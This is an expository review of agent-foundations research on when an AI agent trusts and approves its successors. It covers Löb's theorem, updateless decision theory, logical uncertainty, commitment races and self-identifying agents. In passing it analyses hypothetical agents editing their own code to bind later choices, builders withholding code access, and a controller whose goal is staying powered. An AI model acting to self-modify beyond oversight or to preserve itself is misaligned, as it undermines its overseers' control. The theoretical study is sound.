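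The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", and let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then S is true". If T proves L, then it also proves that it proves L, and from these two it proves S. By our supposition, S is then true. So if T proves L, S is true, which is what L states. This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves L. T therefore also proves that it proves L, and so it proves S.

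The parent needs step 2 only because it can't predict the child. If it knew the child would open the vents on Tuesday, it could look for its own proof that opening the vents keeps the plants alive. It accepts every proof in T that it has examined, but it can't establish in T that all the proofs it hasn't examined are right.

The parent can avoid this problem by using a stronger system than its child. Let T₁ contain everything in T₀, plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true. A parent that uses T₁ can prove step 2 for a child that uses T₀. But the child can't prove step 2 for another agent that uses T₀, so any agent it builds must use a weaker system. If we extend this construction to a sequence of systems from T₀ up to T₅, an agent that starts with T₅ can have five generations of descendants. The last of them uses T₀ and can't approve a successor that uses any system in the sequence.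 Each generation can also prove less than its parent could. For example, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ can't prove about itself unless it is inconsistent. Successors are meant to do better than the original agent, but the later ones may miss good actions that it would have found.

The Gödel machine has a similar problem. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine may easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof search is worthwhile, since it has to show only that the change is an improvement, not how large it is. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good, and the machine will choose them by the proofs it finds. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, and a consistent machine of this kind can't prove that its own axioms are consistent.

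### Probability instead of proof

An agent that maximises expected utility only has to find its successor likely enough to succeed, and doesn't need to prove that it will. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

The theorem doesn't hold if provability is replaced with high probability. A system can prove "if I give S a probability of at least 90%, then S is true" without being able to prove S. For example, let S be "two plus two is five". The system can prove that S is false, so it knows that it gives the opposite of S a probability very close to 1. If it also knows that its probabilities for a statement and its opposite add up to 1, it knows that it gives S less than 10%. As with the two bills, the false "if" part makes the whole "if-then" statement true, so the system can prove that statement but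 still can't prove S. This argument doesn't work for provability in ordinary logic, because a system that has proved that two plus two is not five can't rule out that it will also prove the opposite. Ruling that out would amount to proving its own consistency.

Reasoning about one's own probabilities also leads to paradoxes. One example is the statement "you give this statement a probability below 30%", which is true if you give it 29% and false if you give it 30%. A framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues avoids the contradiction by letting a system know its own probabilities to any precision, but never exactly. The system can be sure that its probability for this statement is between 29.99% and 30.001%, but not which side of 30% it is on. This uncertainty also blocks the proof of Löb's theorem at the step where T checks its own proofs.

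Avoiding the theorem doesn't show that any agent will trust its successor. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 post about Christiano's framework, warned that the Löbian obstacle remained. Researchers still needed a version of the framework that a computer could run and a demonstration of how a self-modifying agent would use it. Armstrong didn't offer a positive result either, but Demski and colleagues set out to provide one for agents that follow updateless decision theory.

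### A model of editing one's own responses

In their model, an agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. This trust depends on which modifications are possible. It may hold between an agent and its later self, or between a person and a machine. *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join this research, describes self-trust as the bottleneck in avoiding harmful self-modification.

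A desirable property will rarely tile, or persist from each agent to its successor, unless other properties do too. Suppose a greenhouse agent never floods its plants. Its successor might be just as unwilling to flood them but no longer able to tell when a valve is stuck. To prove that the agent's descendants will never flood the plants, we would have to show that they keep this ability too.

Demski and colleagues call an observation paired with a response a *policy-point*, so a policy is a set of policy-points, one for each observation. A *self-modifying action* also forces the agent's responses to certain other observations. Every such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing in the agent. For example, a robot that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron can also move the iron in the same way without touching anything.

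The *effective policy* describes how the agent behaves once its edits have taken effect. We find it by replacing a self-modifying response with its harmless counterpart, writing into the policy the responses that the original would have forced, and repeating until no self-modifying responses are left. Suppose the greenhouse controller can edit its code when it receives a "service" message, before it first reads the sensor.

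| Observation | Policy | Effective policy |
|---|---|---|
| "Service" | Change the response to "dry" to watering | Pretend to make the change |
| "Dry" | Leave the valve shut | Water |
| "Wet" | Leave the valve shut | Leave the valve shut |

The model simplifies editing a good deal. Edits always work, and they can't depend on the agent's present responses, so "do the opposite of what you do now" is not a possible edit. The procedure must also end with a single result, which excludes edits that undo each other forever and edits whose combined result depends on their order. Since the model has no clock, anyone specifying a problem must also leave out edits that would change the past.

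### Fairness and coordination

Theorem 1 is about UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. The theorem needs only Policy Fairness, the assumption that policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy that behaves the same way without it, so the two have the same expected utility. No self-modifying policy can therefore be strictly better than every policy without self-modification.

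The theorem allows the agent to modify itself when doing so doesn't change the value of its policy. If editing carries no penalty, the controller's self-modifying policy is worth 9.24, the same as one that waters on "dry" from the beginning. UDT 1.1 may choose either, so a proof that the agent has no incentive to change itself doesn't determine a unique successor.

Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying for another reason. UDT 1.1 chooses all its responses in a single calculation, so it never makes a decision that relies on another it can't predict. They also think nobody could build a powerful agent that worked through one such enormous calculation. They find UDT 1.0 more promising because it considers one response at a time and may be uncertain about the rest.

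But UDT 1.0 sometimes has a good reason to modify itself, as in the two-button problem. Suppose an agent expects to press red both times. If it could press green on "start" and force its later response to be green too, it would expect $10 instead of $5, so it would modify itself.

Theorem 2 excludes such cases with an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each response in that policy must look at least as good, considered separately, as the agent's actual response to the same observation. The agent that presses red violates this assumption because pressing green twice is better overall, but red looks better to it when it considers each press separately.

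To prove Theorem 2, suppose that an agent strictly prefers a self-modifying response after some observation. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is worth as much as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, every response in the effective policy then looks at least as good as the actual response. The effective policy contains the self-modifying response's harmless counterpart, so the counterpart looks at least as good, which contradicts the strict preference.

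Demski and colleagues concede that the theorem relies too heavily on Policy Coordination. The agent trusts its later choices because the theorem assumes that it thinks well of them, which they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". The proof does not require the agent to consider how it will make those choices.

### Knowing the procedure but not the choice

Theorem 3 does require this. Suppose the controller, now running UDT 1.0, can use the morning's service to edit its response to a frost alarm that night. If the alarm sounds, turning on the heater is worth 10 and opening the vents is worth 2. Editing, or pretending to edit, takes up the morning and reduces the payoff by 1. If the controller leaves its code unchanged, it will choose its response when the alarm sounds.

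The theorem makes five assumptions. Under *Limited Self-Modification*, an edit changes exactly one response. That response can't be the one that makes the edit, and its replacement can't itself be an edit. Under *Fine-Grained Fairness*, if the agent would give the response the edit would force anyway, then making the edit is worth as much as pretending to make it. This assumption failed for Alice when she chose a program to play against Bob's.

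*Faith in Joint Argmax* is an assumption about the best pair of responses, one to the service message and one to the alarm. "Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest score. The agent may know its alarm response only as "whichever response belongs to the best pair". The assumption is that the agent expects to do at least as well knowing only this description as it would if it knew the specific response.

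*Action Coordination* requires the agent to be certain that the alarm response it would choose separately is the one in the best pair. *Knowledge of Decision Procedure* requires it to be certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0's rule, though it need not know what it will choose.

With these assumptions, the agent can compare an edit that forces it to turn on the heater with leaving its code alone.

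| What the agent supposes | Value | Reason for the step |
|---|---|---|
| It edits its alarm response to "heat" | 9 | Heating is worth 10 and editing costs 1 |
| It pretends to edit, and will heat anyway | 9 | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| It leaves its code alone, and will heat anyway | 10 | It saves the cost of pretending |
| It leaves its code alone, and will give the best alarm response | 10 | Heating is the best response |
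| It leaves its code alone, and will give whichever response belongs to the best pair | At least 10 | Faith in Joint Argmax |
| It leaves its code alone, and will give whichever response UDT 1.0 selects | At least 10 | Action Coordination |
| It leaves its code alone | At least 10 | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The value never falls from one row to the next, so the edit can't be worth more than leaving the code alone. If the edit had forced the controller to open the vents, the first two rows would be worth 1, the third 2, and the fourth 10.

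In the last three rows, the agent doesn't need to know that it will turn on the heater. It trusts its choice because it knows how it will choose. Theorem 3 therefore respects the Vingean Principle in a way the other two theorems don't.

Like them, the theorem shows only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself. If editing took no time, forcing the heater could tie with leaving the code alone, and the agent might do either. The theorem also doesn't depend on what the utility function contains. A successor that has lost its concern for cucumbers can meet all five conditions, and then it won't strictly prefer to edit itself either.

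### How much faith is needed

Suppose the controller thinks in the morning that its calculation that night has only an even chance of selecting the heater. It values leaving its code alone at ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6. Editing the code to force the heater is worth 9, so it makes the edit. Such doubt would be silly with two options and known values, but normal if the later choice were as complicated as a chess move. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out this doubt.

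Demski and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is very strong. The agent must estimate the value of its later choice correctly, or too generously, before it knows what the choice will be. Knowing only that the choice will be the best one available is not enough. The agent doesn't have to predict its successor's actions, but it must be as sure of their value as if it could. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

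Demski and colleagues call the restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe". An agent that can change only one response at a time can't replace its whole program, or hand over to a more capable machine that responds differently to thousands of observations. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the kind of successor that makes the Vingean Principle necessary. They expect that someone could weaken the restrictions considerably, but they think some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience. A permanent change can affect infinitely many later responses, so the agent will never have seen all the results.

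The proof also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, because the agent must consider what its later self will expect from each response. Christiano's framework can handle such reasoning without contradiction, but no real computer could run it. Demski and colleagues think a realistic theorem would have to describe agents that are uncertain about the results of their own calculations.

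An earlier version of Theorem 3, included in an appendix, assumes that learning one response never changes which other response is best. This excludes the two-button problem, where the better choice for each press depends on the other press. The version in the main text can still apply to an agent that is certain it will press green both times. This is an improvement, but the agent still has to start with the right beliefs about itself, as UDT 1.0 agents always did.

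### Later work on trust

Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement on the first. The first paper treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are known and certain. In the second, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. The controller could then allow for the possibility that opening a valve will short-circuit its own chip. This suits an agent made of the same stuff as the world around it, because there may be no clear line between such an agent's actions and its self-modifications.

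The work on Löb's theorem has become less central. In the discussion under *Seeking Collaborators*, one researcher reports losing interest in it because probabilistic results seem strong enough and need solutions that look much less suspicious. The strength of Faith in Joint Argmax is a reason for caution about this judgement. An agent that reasons by probability doesn't have to prove its successor's reasoning sound, but in Theorem 3 it still has to think very highly of that reasoning.

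MATS's *Abram Demski*, a 2026 description of a research stream at a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, sets out a different model of trust. It represents agents that update on what they learn as *logical inductors*, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute. One inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and another the progress of AI. The question is when one should trust the other. The agent in Theorem 3 could at least be certain that its later self would use the same decision procedure, but people deciding whether to trust an AI may not know what procedure it uses.

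## An agent too limited to write out its policy

A greenhouse controller that remembers ten readings has far too many policies to write down, but its observations are easy to describe and every policy has a definite score. An agent that also learns by thinking lacks both advantages, because it can't list in advance the states of belief its thinking might lead to, and it doesn't yet know everything that follows from its current beliefs. Such an agent can't follow the rule "pick the best policy under the prior" because it can't write out the policies or calculate their scores.

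### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Suppose Omega plays its game with the trillionth binary digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is 1, Omega gives the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid had it been 0. Omega could let the agent choose the digit's position before explaining the game, to show that it hasn't picked a digit it already knew to be 0.

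The definition of pi determines the digit, so the agent has all the information it needs but hasn't done the calculation. This kind of uncertainty is called *logical* or *computational uncertainty*. An agent with unlimited computing power would never be unsure about the digit, though it would still have to look at a coin to see how it landed.

If a prior already contains every consequence of arithmetic, it gives the true digit a probability of 1. If that digit is 0, paying is worth −$10 under this prior, so even an updateless agent refuses. An agent that hasn't done the calculation gives each digit a probability of ½, which makes paying worth $45, as it was with the coin. The best policy therefore depends on how much the agent had calculated when it fixed its prior.

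Some people would pay when the outcome depends on a coin but not when it depends on a digit of pi. They argue that the coin could have landed the other way, whereas a different digit would contradict the rest of mathematics. But the agent can't tell which digit is impossible until it has done the calculation, and before then it would commit to paying. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* compares a related problem to poker, where players gain by acting the same way whether or not they have a secret to keep.

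### A successor cleverer than its maker

In the simple models of updateless choice, the agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs from the beginning. It picks a policy, and its later selves follow that policy without thinking. In *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017), Garrabrant points out that an agent that learns by calculating can't do this, because its later selves will know more mathematics than it does.

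Suppose the greenhouse controller wants its successor to use a weather simulation that is too large for the controller to run. The simulation gives forty yes-or-no results, so a table with a response to every combination would need 2⁴⁰ rows, or about 1.1 trillion, and the controller would have to work out the best response for each row. Instead, it has to install a program that will work out its response when the results come in. Unlike an agent that is unsure only about coins, which hands control to a simple rule it understands, the controller has to hand control to a program that is more powerful than itself and that it doesn't understand.

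Garrabrant calls this problem *robust delegation*. He argues that an agent's past and future selves can avoid conflict only if a single agent stays at the centre of control throughout. This agent must be simple enough for the earliest self to follow, and the latest self must use its greater abilities on this agent's behalf.

This describes the form a stable successor would take, but doesn't specify which simple agent should be at its centre. The copy in blue room 1 could freeze its values at any of three stages, and each gave a stable successor. Garrabrant's requirement doesn't determine which stage it should use either.

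### Beliefs before much thinking

A common argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The argument assumes that the bookmaker has the same information as the bettor and knows every logical consequence of it. A bookmaker who has calculated the digit of pi is therefore certain to win against an agent that gives it even odds.

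Demski and colleagues therefore start from logical induction, which requires only that an agent's beliefs can't be exploited by a betting strategy that is short to describe and needs little computing. An agent needs time to meet even this standard, and before it has done much thinking, its beliefs can be almost anything.

Choosing a successor by one's earliest beliefs is a problem when those beliefs are poorly founded. Suppose one agent begins by giving the digit 0 a probability of ½, and another begins with 0.95 for no good reason. The first values paying Omega at $45, and the second values it at −10 × 0.95 + 100 × 0.05 = −$4.50. The two agents have the same utility function and method of reasoning, but they install different successors because of beliefs that both would have corrected after a little more thought.

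Demski and colleagues want an agent to act as if it had updated on its calculations whenever that benefits it. They model this on the game with practice flips, where an updateless agent used the flips only if Omega took them into account. They don't yet know which conditions on an agent's beliefs would make it treat calculations the same way.

One difficulty is saying what the agent observes when it learns by thinking, since its beliefs change without any input from a sensor. Demski and colleagues replace the observation with the full list of the agent's beliefs, so that a policy assigns an action to every possible state of belief. A list of the facts the agent knows would not be enough, because it would leave out exactly what the agent has inferred from them so far.

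The full list of its probabilities is too long for the agent to think about. For example, if a notebook holds probabilities only for statements of up to 100 characters, a statement that describes the whole notebook is much too long to have a probability in it. A logical inductor has the same problem at every stage, because it has probabilities for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those probabilities is far longer than any statement it has considered. To calculate an expected utility in the updateless way, it would need a probability for each such list.

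In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat has proposed adding rules for statements too large to have probabilities yet. With these rules, one can interpret the changes that come from thinking as ordinary Bayesian updates, which gives the agent something to treat as observations. The agent must still predict what would happen if it responded to one of these enormous observations in a particular way. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further rules would help. One is that an agent confident that every case has some property should be equally confident about each particular case, even if the statement about it is very long. They expect the resulting theorems about trust to be more realistic than their present ones, "if still woefully unrealistic".

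### Choosing whom to follow

On one view, an updateless choice is made by another agent that knows less. In the standard theory, this other agent knows as little as possible. But an agent that knows too little can't calculate a policy or even write one down, so a real agent has to decide how much to ignore. It ignores information by following the decision of a less informed agent, so its own choice is which of these agents to follow. It has to choose based on what kind of agent each one is, without first looking at what each would decide. The agent it follows could even be a moral principle, or the knowledge two agents have in common, as long as it takes a form that can make decisions.

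For example, when Omega asks for the $10, the agent could follow a guide that knows everything the agent knows except the digit, and that guide pays. A guide that has also forgotten the terms of the game can't tell whether paying is worthwhile. If the guide has forgotten what money is for, it has no clear preference about keeping $10, so it can't advise the agent.

Setting a fact aside is different from losing a value. The agent that pays Omega still knows the digit and can use it for anything else. It ignores the digit because doing so scores better under its own utility function, applied before the calculation, and it can stop if it discovers a mistake. The successor without u2 had no reason to want its concern for cucumbers back. Ignoring the digit also keeps more possibilities in the agent's calculation, whereas losing u2 removed a value from it.

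The difference disappears if the agent installs the guide permanently. Suppose the greenhouse agent follows a guide that has no concept of a cucumber. While the agent is only taking advice, it can notice that its cucumbers are dying and choose another guide, but once it has replaced its own program with the guide, it no longer cares about cucumbers.

### When to let information matter

*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that being updateless would do much less to solve problems of conflict between powerful AI systems than it seems to. People sometimes dismiss these problems because they expect such systems to be updateless. An agent often gains by letting its actions depend on what it learns, but this dependence can also let others manipulate it.

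In the game of Chicken, two agents each choose whether to insist or yield. If only one insists, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both yield, they get 6 each, and if both insist, they fight and get nothing. An agent that waits to see what the other does and then makes its best response will yield to anyone who insists, so others have a reason to insist. It could avoid this by committing to insist before it learns anything about them.

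Suppose each agent initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will yield to a commitment, and expects to get only 2 if it waits. Committing has an expected payoff of 0.3 × 10 = 3, so both commit, and both get nothing. Even thinking about the opponent is risky, because an agent that realizes its opponent will insist might find that yielding is its best response. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought very much, a situation called a *commitment race*.

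In the discussion under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky objects that updatelessness has nothing to do with refusing to learn. An updateless agent can learn anything safely, because it responds to each piece of information as its past self would have wanted. Suppose that, besides playing Omega's game, the agent can earn $20 from a quiz host by naming the digit of pi correctly.

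| What the agent does | Quiz | Omega's game | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the digit | $10 | $45 | $55 |
| Calculates the digit and updates on it | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Calculates the digit but uses it only in the quiz | $20 | $45 | $65 |

The updateless agent in the last row does best.

Soto agrees, and says the problem is deciding which actions should depend on which information. The agent in the last row could decide correctly because it knew about both games in advance. In Chicken, the right decision depends on what the other agent is like, and an agent that investigates first has already let its choice depend on what it finds. Agents with different priors will decide differently, and nothing guarantees that their decisions will be compatible.

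Greater intelligence may not make coordination easier. Soto points out that an improving Go player finds it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share. It is an open question which ability grows faster, so Soto's argument gives a reason to doubt that coordination will be easy but doesn't prove that it will fail.

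One commenter proposes that agents should update on their calculations but not their observations. Such an agent always has a reason to think clearly, so commitment races would end reasonably, and it could still cooperate in the more common problems involving prediction. It would lose money in games where Omega uses a digit of pi, but the commenter accepts this because such games are probably rare.

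Soto replies that the line between calculation and observation isn't sharp. For example, an agent that knows exactly how someone tossed a coin can calculate how it will land instead of observing it. The commenter answers that we can still define the line for any particular agent by separating what comes in through its sensors from what it works out internally. That seems right, but Soto's second objection applies even if the line is sharp. Other agents might not show the same restraint, and could exploit an agent that always updates on its calculations.

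### Open-minded updatelessness

In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, Demski looks for a compromise between updating and never updating. He imagines that Omega comes back every week and asks for money based on the same coin toss. With the figures used so far, an agent that pays for 100 weeks loses $1,000 if the coin landed heads and gains $10,000 if it landed tails. Before the toss, this policy had an expected value of $4,500, so an updateless agent keeps paying. Demski expects that by the hundredth week many people will feel foolish for giving up so much to help a world that never existed, and even more so if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

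The standard answer also assumes that the prior contains no one like No-mega, who rewards agents that would have refused. Demski's example is a world of lizards who reward agents for updating. If the prior gives that world a 50% chance, an updateless agent may refuse Omega to earn the lizards' reward, even after seeing that it lives on Earth.

His proposed condition, *Eventual Learning*, lets the agent update its prior on its experience after a delay. Let P₀ be the original prior and Pₙ that prior updated on everything the agent had learned by week n. In week t, the agent makes an updateless choice using P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit.

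For example, f(t) could be one-tenth of t, rounded down. If the agent learned in week 1 that the coin landed heads, its prior includes this fact from week 10 onwards. It pays Omega for nine weeks, losing $90 in total, and then stops. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent's prior never includes the latest toss, so it keeps paying and makes money on average.

By the original prior, stopping is a mistake. Paying for nine weeks is worth 9 × $45 = $405, while paying for all 100 is worth $4,500, so an agent that can edit itself at the beginning would want to remove the delayed updating. Demski discusses this objection. He also discusses another way to make updateless agents learn, which is to keep the prior fixed but choose it so that an agent's actions in one possible world can have only a limited effect on others. One would then have to explain why that limit should hold in reality.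 He also says that he doesn't necessarily endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality, and uses it mainly to show how an updateless agent can fail to learn.

Demski's main defence is that we don't know which prior to give an updateless agent. Suppose we have narrowed it down to two candidates, and an AI could work out which one represents our beliefs. If acting on the wrong one, or even on an equal mixture of the two, would be catastrophic, we would want the AI to find out which is right and drop the other. Demski thinks we are in the same position ourselves, because we are still working out which prior we should endorse.

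A critic replied that an ordinary updateless agent would handle this, since "find out, then act on the answer" is a policy like any other. The response to this objection uses the example of an AI that considers it equally likely that it should value rainbows or puppies. Making rainbows is worth 100 in a world where rainbows are the right value, while making puppies is worth only 90 in a world where puppies are, because they are harder to produce. The AI will observe which world it is in.

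| What the AI makes | Each value counts only in its own world | Each value counts in both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbows in both worlds | 50 | 100 |
| Puppies in both worlds | 45 | 90 |
| The right thing in each world | 95 | 95 |
| The wrong thing in each world | 0 | 95 |

In the middle column the critic is right, and the best policy is to learn the answer and act on it. In the last column, the two possible values are "nosy neighbours", meaning that each applies to what happens in other worlds as well as its own. The AI then makes rainbows everywhere, even after learning that it should value puppies.

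It is at least mathematically possible to value rainbows in a world where one values puppies, though the critic doubted that this makes sense. A utility function that assigns value to the results of calculations would do this if some of those calculations described other worlds. A specification of an updateless agent's values must therefore include whether each possible value counts in worlds where it is not the right one, because two specifications that differ only in this can call for different successors.

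Soto's more general objection to Demski's proposal is that an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe. Someone might punish it for revising its prior, just as someone might punish it for looking at a coin. Demski is willing for the agent to lose in some such cases if it gains enough in others, and hopes that agents can get part of the benefit of both approaches when a problem repeats. This aim seems reasonable, but the agent's utility function and prior then also don't determine how long it should wait before it updates.

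Others think updatelessness itself cures bad priors and commitment races. One participant in the exchange *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* answers that the world is so complex that any prior will leave out a great deal. An agent can include the possibility that its prior is incomplete, but the prior has to end somewhere, and the participant expects it to end long before the agent knows enough to commit itself forever.

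### What the builders already know

In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, Cole Wyeth argues from the builders' position that an agent should keep updating at least until it knows more than they do. Suppose its first prior gives equal weight to the actual world and to another world that the builders have already ruled out. An updateless agent would give up $9 in the actual world to gain $10 in the other. Wyeth calls this a tax, and considers it a failure of alignment if the builders care only about the actual world.

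Wyeth is responding to the argument that if agents want to stop updating as soon as they can, we might as well build them updateless. He expects such agents, like the one that got access to its code on Tuesday, to become updateless only about future decisions. An agent that stops updating later, when it knows more, gives up less for the sake of worlds that don't exist.

An agent with access to its own code might not wait that long. Builders could withhold access until the agent knows roughly what they know, or try to design an agent that doesn't want to modify itself yet. Wyeth finds it reasonable to withhold access, even though the agent would still change itself if it could. He similarly advises people who want to become updateless to start from their recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know now, though he doubts that people can bind themselves so firmly.

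If the builders' prior measures how much they care about each world, and the agent cares about each world as much as they do, the builders would not think of the $9 as a tax.

### An agent that predicts itself

Even an agent with unlimited computing power can find it hard to rely on its later choices. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) studies such an agent when it is part of the world it acts on. Reward-maximising AIXI can't predict agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth adds a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. The agent then plans only its next action, and can predict its later ones in the same way as it predicts everything else.

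This helps when something may interfere with the agent. Suppose a robot is cleaning up after a nuclear accident, and radiation in one room scrambles its circuits and makes it misbehave. An agent like AIXI assumes it will carry out whatever it plans, so it keeps entering the room, each time planning to behave properly. The self-predicting agent can learn that it misbehaves there.

But an agent that only forecasts its later actions may not trust itself enough. Wyeth describes one that could swim to a better island, but could also choose to sink once in the water. Suppose reaching the island is worth 10, staying put 6 and drowning 0. If the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will choose to swim, jumping in is worth only 5. So it stays, and never discovers that it would have swum. Like the controller that doubted its response to the frost alarm, it would edit its code to force the right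 choice if it could.

An agent that planned the whole route in advance would jump in, but it would again be assuming that nothing can interfere with its plans. Wyeth offered a theorem that an agent with enough trust in itself does almost as well as possible, but has since marked the theorem as broken because the agent may underrate actions it doesn't take. The agent in the five-and-ten problem made the same kind of mistake about taking the ten-dollar bill.

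### Which descendant is the successor?

All these agents can at least tell which program is their successor. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, considers systems that can also change the tests by which they recognise themselves. Perrier represents such a system by three operations. U updates the system, D distinguishes its features from one another, and R produces its description of itself. If R relies on D, and an update changes D, then describing the system and updating the description usually gives a different result from updating the system and then describing it. In symbols,

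UR − RU ≠ 0,

except in special cases where the differences cancel out.

Suppose the greenhouse controller counts as its successor any program that keeps the soil within 5% of a target moisture. The controller makes two copies of itself. One changes the limit to 10%, and the other measures leaf moisture instead. Each copy passes its own new test, and both may pass the old one. Perrier concludes that when a system branches like this, its own operations may not determine which descendant is its successor, and that someone needs a rule from outside the system to decide. For ordinary software, people supply such a rule through version records and cryptographic signatures.

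An agent that cares only about its plants doesn't need the rule, because it can compare the two copies by how well the plants will grow, whichever copy counts as the controller. An agent needs the rule if its utility function refers to the agent itself, as when a controller's goal is to stay powered. Such an agent can't evaluate either copy until something determines which of them, if any, is the controller.
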